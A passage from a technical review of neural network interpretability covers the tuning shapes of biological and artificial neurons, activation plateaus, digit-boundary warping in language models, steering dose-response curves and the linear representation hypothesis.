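They then repeated the test on units from a middle layer of ResNet50, an image classifier that uses ReLU. The highest-scoring images alone gave better results than random ones, but adding the lowest-scoring images still improved the results considerably, even though a ReLU unit outputs zero for all of them. Gondur and colleagues explain this with the example of a dog detector. A network trained to predict the detector's responses using only pictures of dogs may learn the small differences between breeds but never learn that cats and aeroplanes produce no response. The low-scoring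 images can therefore be useful for prediction even if they have nothing in common, so this kind of improvement is poor evidence for a second meaning.

An experiment with human volunteers showed a clearer difference between the V4 models and the ResNet50 units. Gondur and colleagues used ten of each, with 100 pairs of images per task. The volunteers guessed which image in each pair would produce the larger response in a particular unit, and were told the answer after each guess. Before some tasks, they saw 36 reference images from the top of the unit's response range, the bottom or both. For the V4 models, images from both ends helped most, and images from only one end were about as useful as none. For the ResNet50 units, images from the top alone worked as well as images from both ends. People could evidently recognise something in the images that suppress V4 neurons, but not in the images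 from the bottom of a ResNet50 unit's range.

### Are the ends opposites?

Gondur and colleagues tested whether V4 neurons with similar preferred images also have similar suppressive images. They described the images at each end of a model neuron's range with 34 visual properties, such as contrast, colour and curve size. For each neuron, they found the neurons with the most similar preferred images and those with the most similar suppressive images, and counted how many appeared in both groups.

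They first tried this on simulated V1 neurons that respond most to one orientation and least to the orientation at right angles to it. Two neurons that respond most to near-vertical edges also respond least to near-horizontal ones, so the two groups overlapped strongly. Shuffling the suppressive orientations among the neurons removed the overlap. In the V4 models, the overlap was small, and shuffling hardly changed it.

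This suggests that the two ends of V4 neurons are unrelated, though the evidence is limited to 219 neurons and 34 properties. V4 neurons respond to a large variety of shapes and textures, so even the most similar neuron in a sample this size may not be very similar, which would hide a real relationship. Gondur and colleagues accept that recordings from more neurons could change the result. The dual-feature researchers compared the images by eye and also found no consistent opposition.

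Both ends seem to draw on the same features. In the dual-feature recordings, an image that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed another, whether the two neurons were in the same monkey or in different ones. Gondur and colleagues found that, averaged over neurons, the preferred and suppressive images hardly differed in any of the 34 properties. Even high contrast, which one might expect to excite a visual neuron, was about as common in the suppressive images as in the preferred ones.

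### What happens when ReLU discards the low end

Gondur and colleagues contrast V4 with ResNet50 partly by skewness. Median skewness was 0.87 in their V4 recordings and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50. In public recordings, it was 1.17 for V1, 0.41 for V4 and 0.69 for IT cortex, so it did not rise steadily along the visual pathway. In ResNet50, it rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 4.43 in a late one.

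However, they measured the artificial units after ReLU, which itself creates skewness. If a unit's pre-activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, their skewness is 0, but replacing the negative values with zero raises it to 1.64. A higher threshold raises it further. The comparison establishes that the outputs of the two systems have differently shaped distributions, but not that the low ends of the pre-activations in ResNet50 are meaningless. In the InceptionV1 curve detector, for example, the negative pre-activations that ReLU discarded had a clear meaning, since they were lowest for curves facing the wrong way.

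An object recognition test by Gondur and colleagues avoids this problem because it used pre-activations. They trained a small network to name the object in a photograph from the responses of a group of units, then removed the low half of each unit's range. To recover the original accuracy, they needed 2.5 times as many V4 models, but only 1.6 times as many ResNet50 units. The ratio of 1.6 suggests that the low ends of ResNet50 units are somewhat informative about objects, since useless low ends would give a ratio of about 1, although Gondur and colleagues conclude that they aren't informative.

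The two systems may also pair their features differently. Suppose feature A raises a V4 neuron's response and feature B lowers it, while one artificial unit has the pre-activation A − C and another has B − D. If only one of the four features is present at a time, subtracting the second unit's ReLU output from the first gives A − B, which matches the V4 neuron. Subtracting the pre-activations gives A − C − B + D, which also depends on C and D. Gondur and colleagues did find that ResNet50's ReLU outputs predicted V4 responses better than its pre-activations, even though the pre-activations contain strictly more information. The gap disappeared when they let the prediction model mix the pre-activations and apply a new ReLU to the results.

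ReLU also makes it hard to say what inhibition does in an artificial network. Suppose two images each inhibit a unit by 5, but the first also excites it by 6 and the second doesn't excite it at all. The unit outputs 1 for the first image and 0 for the second. Without the inhibition, it would output 6 and 0. Inhibition therefore changes the output only when there is also excitation, and a search for the image with the lowest pre-activation may well find one where removing the inhibition wouldn't change the output.

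For this reason, researchers studying vision models proposed in 2024 to look at "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. They split these images into exciting and inhibiting parts to reveal what the unit is built to exclude. For example, fur might strongly excite a detector for dogs' heads, while a cat's ears strongly inhibit it. But the researchers also noted that if a network stores several unrelated features in overlapping patterns of activity (superposition), interference between the features can produce the same mixture of excitation and inhibition. A tense image therefore doesn't prove that the network uses inhibition to tell two similar things apart.

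### Signed neurons in language models

The gated neurons in current language models keep their negative values, so these can affect the output as well as the positive ones. Positive and negative values always push the output in opposite directions, even if the kinds of text that produce them are unrelated.

When a neuron's two ends promote unrelated words, each end also suppresses the other's words, but this is harmless as long as those words are already unlikely in the texts where it happens. Suppose a neuron's output vector makes "was" more likely and "flour" less likely, and the neuron is positive in sentences about the past and negative in recipes. In a recipe where "flour" has a probability of 10%, raising its log-odds by 2 brings it to 45%. In a sentence about the past where "flour" has a probability of 0.1%, lowering its log-odds by 2 brings it to about 0.01%, which frees hardly any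 probability for other words.

A SwiGLU neuron can have two strong ends only if its linear input takes both signs while the gate is open. A negative activation alone doesn't show that a neuron has two useful ends. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has only negative activations when its gate is open, so it is close to one-sided. The sign of these activations is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of the neuron's linear input and output vectors together would make them positive without changing the model's output.

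### How many jobs does a pole have?

Based on preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The 90% figure counts individual poles, which is a lower bar than counting whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have two jobs, one at each pole. The figure is therefore compatible with any mixture of neurons whose poles have opposite meanings and neurons whose poles have unrelated meanings.

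The figure is much higher than earlier ones. A 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but the result also depends on how far down a neuron's activation range the auditor looks. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata argues that weak activations mostly add related topics rather than arbitrary ones, and reports that when only strong activations count, about 97% of the units in some small samples are not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is looser than requiring one main job, because a unit with two related jobs also meets it.

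Weak activations may be important together even though each one is small. In the curve detector 3b:379, activations on images without a matching or flawed curve made up 45% of the total output.

The count also depends on what we call one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training continued, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had followed its training could call this one job with offshoots, while someone who saw only the finished neuron's top examples might count two. Tools can also miss what the examples share. An automated tool labeled some passages that activate the Titanic neuron as unrelated because it considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

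The count of neurons with two unrelated meanings changes again if we judge them by output instead of input. The John neuron, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects but writes one name. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what neurons contribute to the model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

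This measure only checks whether a neuron writes several concepts at once. A neuron has a single activation at any moment, so it writes from only one of its poles. A neuron that wrote "was" from its positive pole and "flour" from its negative pole would count as clean, because it would never write both at the same time. The result is evidence against a single pole carrying a jumble of concepts, but it doesn't show whether the two poles are related.

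### How much depends on the strongest activations

If both poles are useful, a model should depend on activations at both extremes. Tigges and colleagues tested this in another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass through the model, the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

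Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports the view that the negative end affects what the network computes, though some concentration at the extremes is inevitable because a neuron's contribution is proportional to its activation. If activations followed a bell curve centred on zero, the outermost 6% would account for 32% of the summed squares. They report a stronger concentration than that, but it doesn't show what the extremes mean. To study meaning, they traced the circuits that each neuron takes part in, and found that most neurons have one computational role, or one that far outweighs the others. They also tested whether short descriptions predict when neurons fire.

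inneratom-ai asked whether the ablation result extends beyond one model. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token, across all its layers. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, so the number needed still rose.

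| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

To explain what a model did on a particular token, the number of active neurons matters more than their share, and an explanation that included all 286,000 would be long. Some questions can be answered with fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned patterns. A large number of active neurons is therefore not enough reason to use sparse autoencoders instead.

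The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons Tigges and colleagues counted. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, reduced the share needed to 12%.

The router may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there will appear to specialise in law whatever its weights are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. None of these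 measurements tests Cammarata's 90% estimate; inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study for that.

### Which texts the researchers sampled

All the counts of jobs depend on the inputs that researchers examine. A pole that is never strongly active in ordinary web text will look empty, even if it has a clear role in other text. testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection to the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Researchers study a model's internals partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations, so an explanation that works only on familiar text is of limited use. The essay suggests testing neurons on random strings of words, tokens known to make models behave oddly, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

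Rare inputs can change what each end of a neuron's range appears to mean. When Gondur and colleagues looked for the images that produced the lowest and highest responses in one model V4 neuron, they had to search a million photographs before the results resembled those from a search of 30 million.

Tigges and colleagues found that a language model, given only a neuron's description, could write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons and not just a quirk of the sampled text. But a passage written from a description can only provide a stronger example of a function the researchers have already found. A second function that appears only in unusual prompts would still be missing from the description.

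## Thresholds and sharp transitions

Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve shifted the activation of the curve detector 3b:379 by several standard deviations, even though a ReLU unit's output varies continuously with its input. A steep response can come from a single unit, from the property we vary, or from small effects that build up over many layers.

### Kinks, jumps and cliffs

A kink is a point where the slope of a response changes abruptly but its value is continuous. ReLU has a kink at zero. A pre-activation of −0.01 gives 0, and one of 0.01 gives 0.01. At a jump, the output changes by a fixed amount no matter how small the step in the input. JumpReLU, an activation function used in some sparse autoencoders, has a jump, but the neurons of ordinary language models don't. A cliff can be a large jump or a steep continuous rise, so we need a way to measure steepness.

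One usable measure is the distance over which the response goes from 10% to 90% of its range, divided by the spread of the data:

$$W = \frac{x_{90}-x_{10}}{s}.$$

Here $x_{10}$ and $x_{90}$ are the inputs at which the response has covered 10% and 90% of its range, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the input across the data. Doubling the response everywhere leaves $W$ unchanged, because the range doubles too. For texts with dates spread evenly from 1820 to 2020, $s$ is about 58 years.

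| Response | 10% to 90% | $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 1820 to 2020 | 160 years | 2.8 |
| Rises steadily from 1990 to 2010, then stays level | 16 years | 0.28 |
| Switches from 0 to 10 between 1999 and 2000 | less than 1 year | below 0.02 |

Any cutoff is arbitrary, but we could reasonably call a response with $W$ below 0.1 a cliff.

The measure $W$ works only if the response levels off at both ends. A ReLU neuron with a threshold at 2018 would go from zero to its largest observed value in two years, giving a $W$ of 0.03, but only because the texts stop in 2020. Adding later texts would raise $W$.

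### Where sharpness comes from

Some properties have sharp boundaries. A whole number either has three digits or doesn't, so a neuron that detects three-digit numbers responds much more strongly to 100 than to 99. No whole number lies between them, so we can't tell from whole numbers alone whether the response would jump or rise steeply but continuously.

Other properties vary smoothly, and the network makes the transition sharp. A single sigmoid unit with large weights can do this, as can the pair of ReLU units described earlier.

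Successive layers can also produce a sharp transition when each layer's own curve is gentle. Suppose each layer turns a position $t$ between 0 and 1 into $3t^2-2t^3$, which moves values below 0.5 down a little and values above 0.5 up a little. After one layer, the output takes 61% of the interval to go from 10% to 90% of its range. After five layers it takes 13%, and after ten it takes 1.8%. If $t$ is spread evenly, $W$ falls from 2.1 after one layer to 0.06 after ten.

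Researchers can tell these cases apart by blending the activations from two texts at an early layer and varying the proportions smoothly. Any sharp change in the output must then come from later layers.

### Stable regions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel took residual-stream vectors that GPT-2 small produced for real text and rotated them in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random starting vectors had no such plateau.

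Later that year, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined what happens between two plateaus. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word and recorded the vectors $A$ and $B$ at that word after the first layer. They then replaced $A$ with $A+\alpha(B-A)$ using 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the last layer's output moved.

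One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply partway along, and hardly changed after that. For a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different "stable regions", while similar prompts probably share one. But they divided each curve by its final value, so the near-linear shape alone doesn't show whether the two similar prompts produced similar outputs.

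Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models had sharper edges. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the edges sharpened during training, though this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion one. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

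### Polytopes

A stable region is much larger than the pieces into which individual units divide the space. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes these pieces, which mathematicians call polytopes, for ReLU networks. The flat boundaries of two first-layer units can make four polytopes, and those of thousands of units make an enormous number. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers. Within one polytope, the same units are active everywhere, so each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether a single unit is active.

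Crossing one of these boundaries therefore produces only a kink. Janiak and colleagues compared the last-layer gates of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of each path and found that hundreds or thousands had changed sign, although a path between dissimilar prompts usually seemed to cross only one stable-region edge. This count covers the whole path, so it doesn't show that the gates flipped together at the edge, but it makes a single unit's threshold an unlikely explanation for the edge.

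Polytope boundaries are also a weak guide to meaning. In InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, as they expected. The difference grew in later layers but was small. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations, a classifier's answer often changed far from the origin, where there were few boundaries, although they had expected it to change where boundaries were dense.

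### What causes the edges

*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the edges of the plateaus to MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the edges sharper with each layer between the blend and the measurement. Fixing the output of the MLP blocks at its average over the path removed the plateaus, while fixing the output of the attention blocks had little effect. A version of the model without normalisation gave nearly the same curves, although it was fine-tuned from a model trained with normalisation.

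The MLP blocks' sensitivity to input changes also peaked at the edge. Moderately more neurons changed sign per unit of distance there than elsewhere. These results are consistent with many gentle curves that compound over the layers.

Two studies from 2026 found plateaus in newer models. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activations and recorded the angle at which the resulting change near the end of the model first exceeded a set level. They found plateaus in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. One was Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception for Gemma may have depended on the version or the method.

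This angle depends on the direction of the rotation, and is slightly smaller along directions that correspond to one concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built one direction from pairs of prompts that differed in wealth and another from pairs that differed in gender, and tested mixtures of the two. If both directions break the plateau at the same angle, their fitted curve implies that an equal mixture breaks it at an angle whose sine is about 6% larger. Random directions showed no such difference.

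Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations around circles in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models and measured how fast the output changed. Between two activations from real text, they usually found a stretch of rapid change, which they call a barrier. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one region, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly reports that activations assembled from a sparse autoencoder's learned patterns lack the plateaus of real ones. The regions therefore depend on more than the overall spread of the activations.

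### The boundary between 9 and 10

The blending experiments exclude sharp changes in the input. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) instead studies a property that changes sharply, the number of digits in a number, which increases at 10 and 100. In categorical perception, people sort a smooth range of stimuli into categories, and two speech sounds on opposite sides of a boundary, for example, are easier to tell apart than two equally distant sounds on the same side. Cacioli looked for a similar effect in language models at these digit boundaries.

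The models were Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the boundary at 10, Cacioli put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and measured the distance between the models' internal vectors for every pair of numbers. Cacioli then tested how well two formulas predicted the order of these distances. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers. The other added a fixed amount when the boundary lay between them:

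$$d_{ij} = |\log x_i - \log x_j| + b_{ij},$$

where $b_{ij}$ is 1 if the pair straddles the boundary and 0 otherwise. For 9 and 10, the formulas give 0.11 and 1.11. For 10 and 11, both give 0.10. The measure of warping is how much the boundary term improves the rank correlation with the actual distances, averaged over the middle layers.

| Test | Change in correlation across the six models |
|---|---|
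| Boundary at 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| Boundary at 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| Control "boundary" at 15 | negative in every model |
| Control "boundary" at 150 | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Hot and cold, divided at about 22°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Invented words in a stated order | +0.004 to +0.017 |

The controls make it unlikely that the formula with a boundary would fit better no matter where we put the boundary. But warping does not necessarily mean a sharp transition. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers. Even at 2.3 times, it makes up only 13% of the total length of the 16 steps from 4 to 20, so the models place the numbers on a mostly gradual scale with one long step.

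The effect at 100 was 4 to 13 times as large as at 10, but this comparison isn't entirely fair. The numbers around 10 differed by up to a factor of five, while those around 100 ran only from 70 to 130. The logarithmic formula therefore already fitted well around 10, which left less room for improvement there.

Cacioli attributes the warping mainly to the format of the input, since four of the six models use more tokens for 10 than for 9. But the two Llama models use one token for each and still have the long step. They can't detect the extra digit in 10 from the number of tokens, so they must have learned the difference from how people use numbers in text. The temperature test doesn't rule out learned categories either. "Hot" and "cold" have no agreed dividing line, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100°C, so they also crossed digit-count boundaries.

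The warping didn't always come with matching behaviour. When Cacioli asked the instruction-tuned models whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched clearly. Phi had some of the strongest warping, yet its answers were no better than chance. Some of these failures may come from the test format, because several models strongly favoured an option based on whether it came first or second.

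Cacioli also asked the models which of two numbers was larger. Four models were right at least 99.9% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't reveal any effect of the boundary. But they were more confident in the correct answer when the numbers lay on opposite sides of the boundary. Phi showed no such effect.

### Steering as a dose-response test

Cacioli tested whether the models use this boundary by adding a vector pointing from one-digit to two-digit numbers to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence in its comparisons by up to 0.62, compared with typical values of around 8. At layer 16, where the warping was much clearer, the change was only 0.02. A visible boundary in one layer's activations is therefore poor evidence that later layers depend on it.

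Adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its output is called steering. If $h$ is the residual-stream vector and $v$ is the steering vector, the new vector is

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Researchers often obtain $v$ by averaging the activations for texts that have some property, such as cheerfulness, and subtracting the average for texts that don't. If they increase $\alpha$ in small steps and record the output each time, they get a dose-response curve.

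Steering by the same amount can have very different effects in different directions. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model's response curves as the steering vector changes. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the curvature was 50 to 3,727 times as large in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive.

### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

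A steep dose-response curve doesn't require a threshold anywhere in the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model that has no layers after the point of steering. It turns a context's vector directly into a score for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each concept is a separate set of tokens. These assumptions imply that steering changes the probability of token $z$ to

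$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{y} p_0(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before steering. $M(z)$ measures how much likelier the token is in contexts with the concept than in contexts without it, as an average difference in log probability.

Suppose we steer towards cheerfulness and there are only three possible next tokens: "the" with $M=0$, "happy" with $M=2$ and "ecstatic" with $M=3$.

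| Strength $\alpha$ | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | less than 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

The probability of "happy" rises to about 50% and then falls as "ecstatic" overtakes it. A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises this average, so eventually only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability.

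The combined probability of the two cheerful tokens rises from 10% to 49%, 91% and 99%, which is the start of an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%. The scores behind these probabilities change linearly, so the S-shape comes entirely from converting scores to probabilities.

The same theory predicts that weakly steering a perfectly trained model in any direction worsens its predictions on ordinary text. The model's loss is already as low as it can be, so for small steering strengths $\alpha$, positive or negative, the loss rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$.

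Real transformers differ at large strengths because they normalise the residual stream. Suppose $h$ is (0, 3) and $v$ is (1, 0). The angle between $h + \alpha v$ and $v$ is 45° when $\alpha = 3$, 5.7° when $\alpha = 30$, and 0.6° when $\alpha = 300$. Normalisation removes the extra length, so the last tenfold increase rotates the vector that later layers receive by only about 5°. Each block normalises its input, which limits how much it can add in response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the final scores therefore approach a limit that depends on the steering vector but not on the prompt.

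They tested these predictions on eleven language models with twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. Most of the concept-related tokens they plotted rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. To measure each concept's overall presence, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another language model judge them. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose on both sides of zero and then levelled off.

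The match is good for such a simple theory, but the tokens that dominated under strong steering had the highest $M$ only when the researchers steered at the last layer. When they steered at earlier layers, the remaining blocks changed which tokens dominated.

### Flips and collapses in small models

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured steering curves in nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Jeong scaled each emotion vector to a fraction of the residual stream's length and added it at every layer. When GPT-2 was steered from aggressive to calm text, increasing the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 reduced the probability of anger, as measured by a separate emotion classifier, from 0.945 to 0.041. The probability of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527.

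This looks like a sharp transition, but Jeong tested only five strengths, and none between these two. The models also always chose the most likely next token. If "angry" has a probability of 51% and "calm" has 49%, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. The text can therefore change abruptly even if the activations change gradually.

Stronger steering eventually degraded the text some models generated. Jeong compared perplexity at strengths 0.005 and 0.05. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it is high when a language model predicts the text poorly.

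| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Jeong's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | 47.5 | 41.4 | coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | repetitive |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | incoherent |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | incoherent |
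| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | incoherent |
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | incoherent |

Perplexity alone doesn't show whether a model has collapsed. Gemma-3's perplexity fell because repeated words are easy to predict, but perplexity fell even more in the base version of Gemma-2, whose output Jeong classed as coherent. In these tests, the point of collapse depended more on model family than on model size.

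The best steering strength can also depend on the prompt. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a token's probability peaks varies with the context, so no single strength is best for every input. Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength separately for each input so that the activation landed inside the region for the target language. When steering from English to Chinese, their method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

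## What these tuning shapes imply for the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to its activations usually assume that the activations were sums of meaningful vectors to begin with. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised it in a form that gives each feature its own direction. If a network represents features with strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$ along the directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$, its activation vector is

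$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

If the direction for "in French" is (1, 0) and the direction for "about money" is (0, 1), a French text that is moderately about money might have the vector (1, 0.5). Neurons with thresholds and gates seem to fit this smooth scheme badly.

### Adding and scaling

In July 2024, Olah (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, pointed out that this definition runs two claims together. One is that every feature is one-dimensional, so that a single number times a single direction describes it. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which means that they have two properties:

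- Composition as Addition: the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- Intensity as Scaling: making a feature stronger or weaker makes its vector longer or shorter without turning it.

A feature can have both properties and still need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents colours as the fruit-fly researchers did, with hue as direction and vividness as length. A vivid red is at (1, 0), a pale red at (0.3, 0) and a vivid yellow-green at (0, 1). No single direction captures hue, but a colour's vector still gets longer as the colour gets more vivid, and it can be added to the vector for "round".

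Olah considers the claim that features add and scale more important than the claim that they are one-dimensional. If some features turned out to be multidimensional, researchers could adapt most of their methods with little change. But they would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights, if features didn't add and scale.

### The argument from thresholds

The tuning shapes suggest an argument against the hypothesis:

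1. If a network stores features linearly, its units give graded responses to them.
2. Many units respond in thresholds or gates.
3. Therefore the network does not store features linearly.

Thresholds and gates are common in neural networks because ReLU and SwiGLU build them in. The claim that linear storage leads to graded responses is more doubtful.

A network turns a property of a text into a neuron's response in three steps. It computes how strongly the feature is present, adds the feature's vector scaled by that strength, and later a neuron takes a weighted sum of the result and applies a nonlinear function. The linear representation hypothesis is only about the second step. Elhage and colleagues state that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

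So a sharp threshold can arise before a value is stored in the residual stream. The neuron that switches from 0 to 10 at the year 2000 adds either nothing or ten times its output vector to the stream, and the result is still a sum of scaled vectors. A SwiGLU neuron also adds a scaled vector, however curved its level sets are. A threshold or gate can also arise after storage, when another neuron reads the vector.

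### Why a neuron that reads overlapping features needs a threshold

A residual stream with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use superposition, in which features are represented by directions that are only nearly at right angles. This works if few features are present at once, but features can interfere with one another because each one's direction overlaps slightly with some of the others.

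Suppose feature A's vector is (1, 0) and feature B's is (0.2, 0.98). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.2. A neuron that reads A has weights (1, 0) and a bias of −0.3, so its output is $\max(0,\; A + 0.2B - 0.3)$.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

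Without the bias, the neuron would respond every time B occurred. The threshold prevents these false alarms but also makes the neuron miss A at a strength of 0.25. The stored vector is an exact sum in every row, so the nonlinearity comes entirely from how the neuron reads it. A linear code in superposition would therefore need one-sided responses with a threshold.

Elhage and colleagues found this solution in small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Without a ReLU at the output, the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions. With a ReLU, and with features that were usually absent, they stored more. When five features shared two dimensions and each was absent 90% of the time, their directions formed a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with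 the other two. When only one feature is present, ReLU alone removes the negative interference, and a bias of −0.31 removes the rest.

Thresholds are therefore not evidence for or against linear storage. A network needs some nonlinearity to compute anything more than a weighted sum, whatever code it uses. To test for linear storage, we have to check whether the vector for A and B together is the sum of the vectors for each.

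### Easy to store, hard to read

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate a hypothesis about how features are stored from one about how they are read. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature, up to a small error.

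The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the one that stores it. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along (1, 0) gives 0.6 for a happy text without a cat, while reading it along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

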